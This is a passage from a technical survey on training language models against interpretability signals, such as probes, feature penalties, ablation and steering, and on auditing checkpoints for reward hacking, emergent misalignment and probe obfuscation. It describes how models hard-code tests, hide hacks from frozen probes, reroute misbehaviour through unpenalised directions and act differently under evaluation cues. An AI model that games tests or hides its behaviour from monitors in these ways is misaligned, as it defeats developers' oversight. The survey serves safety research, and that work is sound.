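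Ten probes fitted to different examples detected the same thing but pointed in largely different directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.25. Each probe therefore probably relied on many numbers that, like h₂, could change without making the text less toxic.

In the loss experiment, Wehner and Fritz trained the model to predict 10,000 toxic comments. They added the probe's probability to the loss, with λ = 1, so that the model would learn from the comments without becoming as toxic. For comparison, they also used probes only to choose data for DPO. The original model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 comments, and DPO trained it to prefer the response with the lowest probe score to the one with the highest. In another run, the text classifier chose the pairs.

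| Training | Toxic responses | AUC of the training probes | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, no penalty | 38% | 97.4 | 95.7 | 95.8 |
| Toxic comments, one probe in the loss | 35% | 94.2 | 94.7 | 97.3 |
| Toxic comments, ten probes in the loss | 35% | 95.8 | 94.3 | 95.7 |
| DPO, text classifier chooses | 11% | – | 86.6 | 77.0 |
| DPO, one probe chooses | 14% | 97.7 | 93.8 | 92.6 |
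| DPO, ten probes choose | 15% | 98.7 | 99.4 | 99.2 |

The original model gave toxic responses 22–23% of the time. DPO reduced that rate, while training on toxic comments raised it with or without the penalty. The penalty changed the rate by 3 percentage points on 100 test prompts, with a standard error of about 7 points, so there is no good evidence that it worked. Stronger penalties didn't clearly help. Across penalty weights (λ) from 1 to 1,000 and three ways of combining ten probes, the rate ranged from 32% to 42%, compared with 40% without a penalty.

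One likely reason is that the model had to predict comments people had already written, so it could lower the penalty only by changing its activations. In reinforcement learning, a penalty can also make toxic responses less common.

The probe in the loss became slightly less accurate, and a new probe worked as well as one fitted after ordinary training. That fits the commenter's guess, but this penalty hardly changed the model's behaviour, so the result may not hold for a more effective one. Wehner and Fritz also think that training lowered the scores of both toxic and harmless text, which would make the old threshold too high without affecting the AUC.

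They also report that after DPO, toxicity was easier to detect when probes had chosen the pairs than when the classifier had. They attribute this to the model having to preserve the features that distinguished the preferred responses. But a model that is toxic 11% of the time gives only about 11 toxic responses to 100 prompts, and an AUC based on so few could easily be off by 7 points or more. They also trained each model only once.

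### Penalising features that have passed a causal test

The two-number example suggests penalising only what the behaviour depends on. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) did this in *BLOCK-EM* by testing each feature with an intervention before adding it to the loss.

The experiment was meant to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad examples starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,900 examples of wrong financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers to general questions from 0% to 40%. The model was supposed to learn the bad financial advice without the broader misbehaviour. This is an odd goal, but it tests whether a penalty can block one effect of training without affecting another.

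They compared sparse-autoencoder features in the original and misaligned models, and shortlisted those that had changed most. They then steered the original model along each feature to see whether it became misaligned, and steered the misaligned model the other way to see whether it recovered. They kept 20 features that did both. During training, they compared the strength z of each feature in the policy with its strength z⁰ in a frozen copy reading the same text, and added λ times this penalty to the loss:

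L_block = average over tokens of [ Σ max(0, z − z⁰)² + Σ max(0, z⁰ − z)² ]

The first sum covers features that grow with misalignment, and the second covers features that shrink. For a feature in the first group, a rise from 1.0 to 1.5 adds 0.25 to the penalty, and a fall to 0.5 adds nothing. So unlike the toxicity penalty, this one can't be reduced by pushing a feature below its normal level.

Misalignment fell from 40% to 21% at λ = 1,000 and to 2.8% at λ = 100,000, but at the higher value 12% of the answers became incoherent. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu also froze the layers after the one they penalised, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% and incoherence stayed near its usual level.

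Penalising the same 20 features also worked for other kinds of bad training data. Across six domains, the penalty cut misalignment by an average of 93%, raised incoherence by 2.7 points and lowered performance on the narrow task by about 4%. Penalising random features, or features chosen only because they had changed most, gave partial protection at best, so the causal test improved on selecting features by correlation.

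However, misalignment returned when training continued for more epochs, even with a strong penalty. Freezing the later layers didn't prevent this, so getting around the penalty didn't depend on changing those layers. Replacing the activations at the penalised layer with the original model's removed the misalignment. A new search at that layer found other features that could cause misalignment, and penalising these as well kept the rate of misalignment lower.

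The model had apparently come to use other directions in the same layer, as happens to h₂ in the example. A developer who checked only the 20 penalised features would have missed the return of the misbehaviour.

### Removing a concept while the model learns

In concept ablation fine-tuning, the developer removes an unwanted direction d from the activations throughout training instead of adding a penalty to the loss. The formula is the same as in a causal test by removal, h′ = h − (h · d) d. Training updates the weights while the direction is missing, and the developer stops removing the direction once training ends.

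The loss is computed from h′, which doesn't depend on h · d, so the gradient of the loss with respect to h has no component along d. In the two-number example, with d = (1, 0), later layers always receive h₁ = 0, so the model can't hard-code and raising h₁ doesn't lower the loss. Training also uses no score that the model could reduce by hiding the concept.

The model could still learn to represent the concept in another direction. But Nanda, who worked on the method, says his point about acceptable alternatives also applies here, because the removal only has to make the bad solution harder to learn than the good one.

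For example, suppose a model could learn to hard-code answers in 100 steps, to solve the problems properly in 150, or to rebuild the hard-coding shortcut elsewhere in 400 if it were removed. Ordinary training would probably produce hard-coding. With the shortcut removed, solving the problems properly would be the quickest to learn. But if the problems were harder and learning to solve them took 1,000 steps, rebuilding the shortcut would be quicker. Training for longer than necessary could also give the model time to rebuild the shortcut.

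Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested removing a subspace from the activations of Qwen2.5-14B. Nadaf ran the same responses through the original model after two different system prompts, one presenting the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. Because the responses were identical, differences in the activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. The main directions of these differences defined the subspace, which Nadaf fixed before training any misaligned model.

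After training on bad advice, 27.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Removing the subspace throughout training reduced this to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. As with single directions, a random subspace is a weak control, and Nadaf acknowledges not running a control that removed as much of the activations as the original subspace did. Nadaf ran a better check on one alternative explanation by leaving in place the part of the subspace that overlapped with the model's usual assistant behaviour, and the rate stayed at 0.0%.

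The model also stopped learning the narrow behaviour. Its score for giving the bad advice in its training data fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf measured both outcomes with the same alignment ratings, so the two results partly measure the same improvement. Still, the intervention didn't separate the narrow lesson from the broad one, whereas Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty mostly did. A useful skill that depended on the removed subspace might also disappear.

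The timing of the intervention also mattered. Removing the subspace only after training, while the misaligned model generated its answers, eliminated about 36% of the misalignment. Training may have given the model other ways to express misalignment, or the later intervention may have been weaker.

### Adding the trait during training

In preventative steering, the opposite of removal, the developer steers the model towards an unwanted trait during training and stops afterwards. The steering direction is a persona vector, the average difference between a model's activations when it shows the trait and when it doesn't. The strength is again α.

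Suppose the training data are easiest to predict with 5 units of malice in the activations. In ordinary training, the weights learn to produce those 5 units. If steering supplies them instead, the weights don't need to produce any, and the malice disappears when the steering stops. Subtracting 5 units during training would backfire, although it seems more natural. The weights would have to produce 10 units to reach the same total, and would keep producing them after the steering stopped.

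Nadaf reports a result from Drake and Eberstadt that fits this account. In a 7-billion-parameter model, steering away from a bad persona during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, while steering in a random direction lowered it. They trained only one model per condition.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, independently tested preventative steering on Qwen2.5-7B. They built an "evil" vector from responses to evil and helpful system prompts, then trained the model on four sets of subtly harmful answers. They also tried mixing in 5% safe examples without changing any activations. They chose safe answers to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did, and left out refusals.

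| Training data | Broad misalignment: no defence / steering / safe examples | Narrow misbehaviour: no defence / steering / safe examples |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% / 0.1% / 0.3% | 51.6% / 51.3% / 52.8% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% / 1.0% / 0.8% | 22.7% / 3.9% / 21.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% / 0.2% / 1.5% | 51.7% / 29.7% / 52.4% |
| Security advice | 26.3% / 1.8% / 1.3% | 16.8% / 6.2% / 18.2% |

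Steering reduced broad misalignment by an average of 97%, and the safe examples reduced it by 94%. Each figure comes from one run, so the difference means little. But steering also prevented much of the narrow learning in three of the four datasets, while the safe examples didn't. A developer with suitable safe data may therefore not need an internal signal for this problem. Steering did leave fewer incoherent answers, and it didn't harm learning on harmless supervised tasks. On a set of questions in Faroese, the steered model scored 48.8%, compared with 41.6% after ordinary training.

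Steering failed badly in reinforcement learning. GRPO alone raised a smaller Qwen model's accuracy on school mathematics from 66% to 91%. With the evil vector added at α = 1, accuracy stayed at 66%, and at α = 5 it fell to 38%. A likely but untested explanation is that the model has to produce its own attempts while steered under GRPO, so it may write few good ones to reinforce, whereas supervised training supplies the correct text regardless of how steering affects the model. Developers who want to prevent reward hacking with this method would be using it in reinforcement learning, where it did worst.

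#### Side effects on refusals

A persona vector can contain more than the trait it is named after. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained three models on examples of hallucination or sycophancy while adding the corresponding vector. They then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

At the highest strength tested, the models trained on hallucinations still showed the trait at rates of 70–95%, but their compliance with one set of harmful requests fell from 61% to 22% in Llama, and from 72% to 4% and 91% to 6% in two Qwen models. General knowledge scores changed by at most 2.1 points in any series of tests, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the drop in compliance.

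Much of the drop in compliance with harmful requests may only have reversed damage from the training data. Without steering, Llama's compliance was 61% after training on hallucinations, compared with 8% after training on sycophancy. Sycophancy steering had smaller effects that varied by test. In the larger Qwen model, compliance on one set of unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59%, while a score on another fell from 67% to 61%.

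These were single runs at strengths up to 3, so they don't contradict Kaczér and colleagues' results with an evil vector at α = 5. But they show that preventative steering doesn't reliably suppress every trait, and that developers should test behaviours other than the one they meant to change.

### Training on swapped activations

Interchange intervention training, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes a counterfactual test part of the loss. The researcher writes a causal model of the task, assigns one of its variables to particular activations, and trains the network to respond correctly when those activations are swapped between inputs.

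Suppose the task is to add three numbers, and the causal model first computes S = a + b and then S + c. For the base input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the answer is 6. For the source input (4, 5, 6), S is 9. If S from the source replaces S in the base, the causal model gives 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher makes the same swap in the network by patching the activations assigned to S from the source run into the base run. Training then penalises any answer other than 12:

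L = task loss + λ · Σ ℓ( N(base, h_S ← h_S(source)), C(base, S ← S(source)) )

N is the network, C the causal model, h_S the activations assigned to S, and ℓ the penalty for a mismatch. The sum runs over pairs of inputs. Because N is differentiable, the gradient passes through both runs, and the network learns to put a + b in the chosen activations and to use the value stored there.

This target is harder to meet than a probe score, because a network that stores a + b in h_S without using it could satisfy the probe but would fail the swap. A network could still pass the swaps through states that ordinary inputs never produce, so a researcher also has to check that the same mechanism operates without intervention.

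The method requires researchers to specify in advance which variables the task involves, how they produce the answer, and which activations should hold each one. Geiger and colleagues later relaxed the last requirement with distributed alignment search, which learns the directions that represent a variable instead of having researchers assign them. Researchers mainly use it to analyse trained networks. The penalty that Grant and colleagues proposed for keeping interventions natural applies to methods of this kind.

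The causal model is easy to write for arithmetic, but nobody can write one for an honest answer to an arbitrary question. For hard-coding, a developer could use a partial causal model that contains only the claim that test values shouldn't affect the program. They could take two prompts with the same specification but different tests, swap the activations at the tests, and penalise changes in the program. That would discourage copying expected values, but it would also stop the AI model from learning anything legitimate from the tests, such as the required output format.

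### Making a model insensitive to test cues

If a model behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested, a developer might try to remove the information it uses to tell. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, trains a probe to recognise the situation from the last layer's activations and trains the model to defeat it. The probe minimises its own error, while the model minimises

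L = L_task − λ · L_probe

where L_probe is the probe's error in telling the two situations apart. In practice, a gradient-reversal layer passes the activations to the probe unchanged, then multiplies the returning gradient by −α. The same calculation improves the probe and makes the model harder for it to read.

The argument for the method starts from a bound. Let Δ be the difference between a model's expected harm in tests and in ordinary use, B the greatest harm a response can do, and I the information its input carries about which situation it is in. Then

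Δ ≤ B · √(2I)

With 0.005 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the gap is at most 10% of B. But the training doesn't change the information in the input, and a probe's failure doesn't show that the activations contain no information. So the bound is a reason to try the method, but it isn't a guarantee about the finished model.

Santos-Grueiro tested it on Qwen and Llama models with three artificial cues. A persona determined whether a model agreed that the Earth is flat, a date triggered insecure code, and a debug mode triggered the release of a memorised secret. None of these cues is a realistic sign of a safety test, and the study measured behaviour by matching text in responses to fixed prompts.

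In Qwen, the probe for the persona fell to chance at a strength of about 0.5, but the model kept agreeing with the false claim until about 1.0. Between those strengths, the cue still controlled the answer although the probe could not detect it. (The paper elsewhere gives 0.06 as the middle of the range where the behaviour changes, so these strengths need checking before reuse.) With the date cue, by contrast, the model could stop writing insecure code while a probe still recognised the date.

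The gap between the probe and the behaviour is a serious problem for auditing. This method repeatedly refits the probe and trains the model against it, the practice Nanda was most wary of. After this training, a probe that finds no awareness of testing is poor evidence that the model is unaware, so the developer needs to change the cue and see whether the behaviour changes.

### Constraining how the model reads the prompt

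*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* applies a KL penalty only to the prompt. A language model computes a prediction for the next token at every position, including positions in the prompt where the next token is already known. The method penalises the policy for making different predictions there from the reference model:

J = R − β · Σ KL(π(· | x₍<t₎), π₀(· | x₍<t₎))

The sum runs over positions t in the prompt x, and x₍<t₎ is the text before position t. The response is free to change.

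On three tasks, the method kept the hacking rate below 3%, compared with up to 100% under ordinary training, and accuracy was the same or better. Steering activations in the prompt also gave a better trade-off between hacking and accuracy than steering them in the response. Swapping prompt activations between models could transfer hacking or reduce it. These interventions support the claim that models learn to hack partly by coming to interpret the task differently. However, the penalty controls that interpretation only indirectly, because activations can change without changing next-token predictions.

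An ordinary KL penalty on the response interferes much more with learning. In the coding experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without a penalty hacked 49.8% of the time under the system prompt used in training. A response penalty strong enough to suppress the hacking also kept accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model, which suggests that the hacking stopped largely because the model had stopped learning. Kaczér and colleagues found a similar effect on algebra problems that redefined the operators, where models scored 30–38% after ordinary training and 0–1% after training with a KL penalty.

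*The Persona Hierarchy Model* partly avoids this drawback by training under one system prompt and applying the response penalty under the default one. Hacking then decreased under the training prompt as well. Both methods let the model change where it needs to learn and keep it stable elsewhere, and neither requires a hacking detector.

### Limiting which weights a signal can change

Gradient routing controls where an update goes. For weight θᵢ and example x, the training step becomes

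θᵢ ← θᵢ − η · mᵢ(x) · gᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient, η the step size, and mᵢ(x) a mask that is 1 if the example may change that weight and 0 if it may not. A developer could send updates from known hacks to a small part of the network and delete that part after training. Hacks without labels would still update everything else.

Routing could also protect a probe, but not if its score is in the loss. If the probe reads layer 20 of 32, its score depends only on the weights up to that layer, so a penalty in the loss has no effect when the mask protects those weights. A penalty in the reward can still work, because it can make hacks less likely by changing layers 21 to 32. If nothing else in training changes the first 20 layers, the same text will always get the same score, as it does with a frozen copy, but the model can then learn only in its last 12 layers.

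If the task reward changes the lower layers, the probe may become outdated even though its own signal never updated them. Routing also doesn't create the separation between beliefs and desires that Byrnes wants, because the developer still has to know which weights hold beliefs and which hold desires.

Nadaf's results show how hard it can be to choose the right weights or directions. Removing the persona subspace from activations during training eliminated broad misalignment, but removing it from the weight gradient left the misalignment rate at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the change. Nadaf then blocked weight updates along a different set of directions, taken from the updates of models that had already become misaligned. The rate of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, and the model lost much of its ability to portray a bad character on request.

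## Running counterfactual tests during training

Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty kept misalignment low at first, but misalignment returned when they trained the model for longer. A developer who tested that model only once could have recorded a success or a failure, depending on when they ran the test. It is safer to pause training at intervals, test the model, and decide whether to continue.

Researchers have tried most parts of such a loop separately. They have read activations every few steps, refitted probes during training, and compared runs with and without an internal signal. But they have mostly run causal tests on finished models. Nobody appears to have published a run that trains on an internal signal, repeats a counterfactual test at every checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), and uses the results to decide how to proceed. The full loop is therefore a proposal, and any thresholds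 for it are illustrative.

### One turn of the loop

Before training the coding model, the developer sets aside 100 programming tasks that training will never use. Each task has two versions, one that shows the three tests and one that hides them. The developer samples programs from the starting model for both versions and records how often it hard-codes, how often it solves the task honestly, and how well the probe separates hard-coded programs from honest solutions.

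The developer also needs to know how small a change these measurements can detect. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, borrows two checks from laboratory science. The first is a null test, which compares two independent samples from the same model, so any difference between them is noise. The second uses known doses, meaning models that the researcher has deliberately spoiled by different amounts. Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on medical advice and varied the harmful share from none to all. A developer could similarly fine-tune copies of the coding model on data in which 0%, 10% or 50% of the programs are hard-coded. If the measurements can't distinguish the 10% copy from the 0% copy, they will also miss a change of that size in the real run.

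Training then runs for 50 steps with the probe's penalty in the reward. The developer saves a checkpoint, repeats the measurements and compares them with those from a control run. If the results are good, training continues. Otherwise, the developer can stop, or roll back to an earlier checkpoint and change something before resuming, such as the size of the penalty or the tasks that invite hard-coding. Without a change, the same problem could recur.

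### Control runs

The control run logs the probe's scores but doesn't use them in the reward. Suppose that after 500 steps, the probe's AUC on a fixed set of labelled programs has fallen from 95 to 70 in the run with the penalty, and from 95 to 85 in the control. Ordinary training then accounts for about 10 of the 25 lost points, and the penalty accounts for the other 15.

Comparing the two runs at the same step can be misleading, because a penalty may slow learning. The penalised model might hard-code less at step 500 only because it has changed less. The developer should also compare checkpoints with the same KL divergence from the starting model.

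Another control keeps the penalty but shuffles the probe's scores among the rollouts in each group. The penalties are then as large as before but contain no information about which programs are hacks. If hard-coding falls as much as it does with unshuffled scores, the probe's ability to identify hacks did not contribute to the reduction.

A single run of each kind is weak evidence. Even the three clean runs in the December 2025 experiment were compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as 63%. Ten clean runs would lower that limit to 26%. A company can't train its largest model ten times, so it would have to repeat the comparison on smaller ones.

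A developer could also branch the main run by training two copies of one checkpoint for another 50 steps, one with the signal and one without. This takes little compute and measures the signal's current effect, but it can't remove the effects the signal has already had on both copies.

### What the tests cost

With 20 checkpoints, 100 prompts in two versions and 30 samples of each, the tests need 20 × 100 × 2 × 30 = 120,000 generations. A training run of 1,000 steps, with 64 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt, needs 1,024,000. The tests add about 12% to the number of generations. They add a smaller percentage to the total compute if the test and training programs are about equally long, because the model doesn't train on the test programs.

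Testing the signal inside the network means repeating the samples with visible tests while removing the probe's direction, which takes another 60,000 generations. A random-direction control takes 60,000 more, bringing the total overhead to about 23%. A full control run doubles the compute.

The precision depends on how the developer divides the samples. Suppose there are n tasks with m samples of each version, the rate of hard-coding is near p, and the true effect of hiding the tests varies between tasks with a standard deviation of τ. The average effect then has a standard error of

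SE = √((τ² + 2p(1 − p)/m) / n)

With p at 50% and τ at 20 percentage points, 100 tasks with 30 samples each give a standard error of 2.4 points. Using 300 tasks with 10 samples each takes the same total number of samples and lowers the standard error to 1.7 points. Taking 30 samples per task is worthwhile only if the developer wants to study individual tasks. Kaplan similarly found that most of the noise came from the model's own variability rather than the AI judge, so adding questions helped more than improving the judge would have.

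Reading activations takes much less compute than sampling programs, because the model only has to process a prompt. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues took such readings every 10 steps in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, suggests checking for general changes in the model's predictions every 25–50 steps and for shifts in its activations at each checkpoint. A developer could read activations often and run the full tests every 50 steps, or sooner if a reading jumps. But 50 steps can be too long to wait, since hacking returned within 22 steps when Beigi and colleagues restored their incomplete tests.

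### What to compare at each checkpoint

The probe's average score on the policy's hard-coded programs can fall because the programs have changed or because the model processes them differently. Scoring the same programs on a frozen copy separates the two. Let s₀ be the score on the frozen copy and sₜ the score on the policy at step t. If y₀ stands for the hard-coded programs from before training and yₜ for those from step t, then

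sₜ(yₜ) − s₀(y₀) = [sₜ(yₜ) − s₀(yₜ)] + [s₀(yₜ) − s₀(y₀)]

Suppose the average score falls from 0.80 to 0.30, and the new programs average 0.60 with the frozen copy. Then changes in the activations account for 0.30 of the fall, and changes in the programs account for the other 0.20.

A probe can score low even when the information is still in the network, so the developer checks by fitting a new probe to the current activations. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) fits one after every layer to catch information that survives elsewhere in the network. The easiest way to get labelled examples is to run old labelled programs through the current model, but that only tests whether the model still represents old kinds of hack, so some examples should come from the current policy. If the policy hard-codes 1% of the time, 3,000 rollouts contain only about 30 hacks,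 and the developer may have to pool examples from several checkpoints.

The developer also needs a detector that works differently from the probe, such as a language model that reads the code. Someone then has to check whether a small set of rollouts are hacks, using hidden tests and a programmer's judgement. These rollouts should be chosen at random, because if the probe chose them, the audit would miss the hacks that the probe misses. The sample also has to be large enough to reveal rare hacks. Even if none of 200 audited programs is hard-coded, the true rate could be 1.5%.

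The last comparison is between the signal's causal effect before and during training. Suppose removing the probe's direction before training cuts hard-coding from 60% to 25%, but removing it at step 500 cuts hard-coding only from 60% to 55%. The model no longer depends much on that direction, so penalising it further would achieve little. The developer should repeat the test with the new probe's direction. If removing that direction substantially reduces hard-coding, the feature has moved there.

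#### When the answers look fine but the readings don't

Behavioural tests can also miss a change. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons before it answers, on medical advice and varied the share that was harmful. The model's internal readings moved steadily as that share rose. But until more than three-quarters of the training data were harmful, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice.

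Kaplan then switched off the reasoning, and the same models' answers shifted steadily with the dose. A developer who had tested only with reasoning on would have dismissed the internal readings as a false alarm. The reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers, so the models weren't writing bad plans and then hiding them. Even filling the reasoning phase with meaningless text hid some of the change. Kaplan tested two small models with deliberately induced faults, but running the audited tasks with reasoning on and off is an easy precaution.

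### Activations drift in ordinary training

Activations also change during training that does not penalise them. Nghiem and colleagues measured this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Before training, they built directions for seven traits, including honesty, power-seeking and sycophancy. At each checkpoint they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model, averaged the activations at the last token, and measured how far the average had moved along each direction.

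In their best-controlled experiment, they trained each model on dangerous answers to questions about extreme sports and, in separate runs, on harmless answers to the same questions. Harmless training moved Llama's activations 72% as far as dangerous training did, and Qwen's 65% as far. Yet at most 0.46% of answers were misaligned after harmless training, compared with 7.4–26.4% after dangerous training. An alarm based only on how far activations move would therefore tend to stop harmless runs or let dangerous ones through.

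A detector that used the pattern across the seven traits missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints on three new datasets and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. A detector based on the total distance missed 24.0% of the dangerous checkpoints. But the pattern-based detector gave little advance warning. Of 24 dangerous runs, it flagged 16 at the checkpoint where misbehaviour crossed the threshold, four earlier and four later.

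The detector also had to learn from dangerous runs. When the researchers withheld the datasets on harmful advice and extreme sports from its training, it missed 68% of the dangerous checkpoints. Most of the experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, the activations shifted much sooner and the same detector missed about 22%. They didn't test reinforcement learning, so nobody knows whether the method would work on the coding model.

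Drift can ruin a probe quickly. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, continued training small models and found that their old probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps. The information was still there. Dingeto recovered it by running the same text through both versions of a model and fitting a map between their activations, which needs no labels:

h_old ≈ A · h_new + c

Applying the old probe to the mapped activations restored its accuracy in all nine cases. A map limited to rotating the activations recovered about half of the lost accuracy.

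Other probes last much longer. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), probes that predicted benchmark results from early checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter model kept AUCs of about 72–77 on later ones. The AUC of another type of probe, on a different model, fell from 67 to 56. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that probes for a text's authorship worked almost as well after post-training when they read the text's own tokens. At the final position, where the model forms its answer, even newly fitted probes did worse after post-training in four of six model families.

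The differences may come from the size of the model, the type of training or the token that the probe reads. A developer can't tell in advance how long a probe will stay accurate, which is another reason to log its accuracy in the control run.

### What the patterns probably mean

No single measurement separates a better model from a worse probe, but together they narrow down the possibilities:

| Likely explanation | Audited hard-coding | Training probe | Newly fitted probe | Removing the probe's direction |
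|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Falls further than in the control, while honest solutions hold steady or rise | Scores fall on the policy and the frozen copy, but known hacks still score high | Works | Still reduces the hard-coding that remains |
| Representation drift | About the same as in the control | Gets worse on the policy, about as much as in the control; still works on the frozen copy | Works | The old direction loses its effect, and the new probe's direction has one |
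| Obfuscation | Stays high while scores fall | Misses more hacks than the same probe does in the control | May work, or may miss the new hacks too | The old direction often loses its effect |
| Probe wrong from the start | Changes little | Scores fall, but high scores never reliably meant hard-coding | Works if the developer uses better examples | Never had much effect, even before training |

These explanations can overlap. A model might hard-code less often while its remaining hacks become harder to detect. Hard-coding might also fall because the model has stopped learning to program. In that case, honest solutions also become less common, as they did in some runs with strong KL penalties.

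Drift and obfuscation are the easiest to confuse, because the old probe gets worse in both. Restoring the probe with Dingeto's map doesn't prove the cause was drift, since a penalty can also cause a shift that a simple map reverses. The control run is more informative, because if the probe gets equally bad there, the penalty probably isn't the cause.

Training might also lead the model to represent hard-coding (copying the expected answers) as a normal way to finish a task. A deception probe's score would then fall because there was less deception to detect, even though the model hard-coded as often as before. The signal would still have failed for the developer's purposes, but a better deception probe wouldn't help.

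### The dispute over retraining the probe

The obvious remedy for an outdated probe is to refit it to the current model. This is uncontroversial if the probe is only used for monitoring, but disputed if the model is also being trained against it.

Nanda thinks a developer who trains against a frozen probe will probably still be able to fit another one afterwards, because the model only has to avoid one direction. If the developer refits the probe every 100 steps, the model has to avoid each new direction as well. Nanda argues that this puts much more pressure on readability itself and will eventually produce a model that probes can't read. He concedes that refitting would probably make the training more effective.

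In the earlier example with two numbers, the model can avoid detection by a frozen probe by lowering h₂, which has no effect on behaviour, and continue hard-coding. A refitted probe would detect the hacks at their new position, and after enough rounds, changing h₂ would no longer prevent detection. The model would then have to stop hard-coding or represent it in a way that no linear probe could detect.

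A commenter on Nanda's essay doubted that the second outcome was likely, arguing that if a model has so far shifted its activations in ways that a new linear probe can follow, it will probably continue to do so.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, is the most direct test of this disagreement. They took two models that readily complied with harmful requests and put a harmfulness probe in the loss. They froze the probe in some runs, and in others they updated it after every training step or replaced it with a new one fitted from scratch.

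The frozen probes failed. Their loss fell to zero, but the models' harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations for harmful and harmless text had shifted together to the harmless side of the probe's fixed boundary. Updated probes followed the shift, and their directions rotated by up to about 90 degrees. With these probes, the models became much less harmful and kept most of their general ability. Updated probes for dishonesty also worked on Qwen3-14B, raising its score on a test of honesty under pressure from 47% to between 63% and 75%, depending on the type of probe.

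The concepts remained readable, without the collapse Nanda had feared, although some later layers became harder to read when the researchers fitted each probe from scratch. After training against updated probes, new linear probes had AUCs of 85–90 for harmfulness (compared with 88–89 in the starting models) and 98–99 for dishonesty. New probes also worked after training against frozen ones, as Nanda had guessed. He was also right about effectiveness.

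This does not clearly show that refitting works. The less harmful models often reinterpreted requests (one answered a request for bomb instructions with a recipe for a "bomb dish") or produced broken text, and almost never refused outright. Broken text made up a large share of the Mistral model's responses. The main readability test used existing labelled texts, so it doesn't show how well a new probe would catch the bad answers the trained models still give. Nanda predicted only that refitting would break probes eventually, which could take more training than these models received.

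How the loss uses the probe probably matters more than how often the developer refits it. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the researchers refitted the probe to a fixed collection of labelled text, and the model could lower its loss by writing text that resembled the harmless examples. The loss did not directly reward making harmful text unreadable to the probe. Santos-Grueiro's method, by contrast, directly rewards the model for defeating the probe, so Nanda's warning applies much more clearly there.

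Dingeto tried training a model to keep its activations readable. He trained small linear classifiers alongside the model to predict chosen content from its activations, and added their errors to the training loss. In a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, new probes could then detect 64 chosen words with AUCs of 97–99, compared with 77–80 without this training. The model's predictions barely worsened.

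But with 512 words and a simpler version of the loss, the classifiers' errors fell even though new probes could not detect the words. The classifiers had learned to predict that every word was absent, which was usually true. Dingeto fixed this by rebalancing the loss. The method needs labels for whatever should stay readable, so using it to keep hard-coding readable would require a reliable supply of labelled hacks.

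For the coding model, updating the probe looks better than training for long against one that no longer works. The developer should keep at least one other reader out of training and fit new probes at every layer for monitoring. A frozen copy needs no refitting, but it can't represent anything the policy has learned since the copy was made.

### When a test becomes a training signal

A test can affect which model is released even if its results are never used as a reward. If the developer releases the checkpoint that hard-codes least often in the test, the result for that checkpoint is biased downward. For example, if all 20 checkpoints really hard-code 10% of the time and the developer audits 300 programs from each, the lowest of the 20 results will typically be about 7% by chance alone. The developer needs new tasks to measure the chosen checkpoint fairly.

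For harmfulness, the Zurich and Tübingen researchers picked the checkpoint with the lowest score on 100 prompts, as long as the model kept 95% of its general ability, and then tested it on 40 different prompts. Their honesty results seem to come from the same 100 prompts they used for selection, so those figures are probably a little too high.

Selecting among checkpoints puts weak pressure on the model compared with a reward. Choosing one of 20 checkpoints conveys at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information, while a penalty can affect all 1,024,000 rollouts. But the pressure builds up if the developer repeatedly rolls back, adjusts the settings and checks the same 100 tasks. Enough attempts will tune the training procedure to those tasks, even if the model never trained on them.

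Matt MacDermott argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* that rejecting models that fail a test is fundamentally different from training models to pass it. Suppose 10% of training runs produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. A developer who discards every model that fails will end up with an aligned one half the time. If the developer trains against the test instead, and misaligned models can easily learn to pass it, the chance stays near 10%. MacDermott acknowledges that real developers search more cleverly than this, and that they can still overfit to a test they use only for selection.

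*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply, denies that rejection always wins. Its argument rests on Bayes' rule:

odds of alignment after passing = odds before the test × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

Training on the test can make it less informative, but it may also make a model more likely to be aligned before it is tested. If it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developer would be better off than if it had used the test only to reject models, even if the test had become useless. According to the reply, training runs resemble one another, so each failure is a reason to expect the next run to fail too. A developer can also afford to discard only a limited number of expensive models.

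Checkpoints from one run are even less independent. If the coding model learns an undetected way to hard-code at step 400, every later checkpoint may have it too. If so, picking among them gives much less protection than MacDermott's example suggests.

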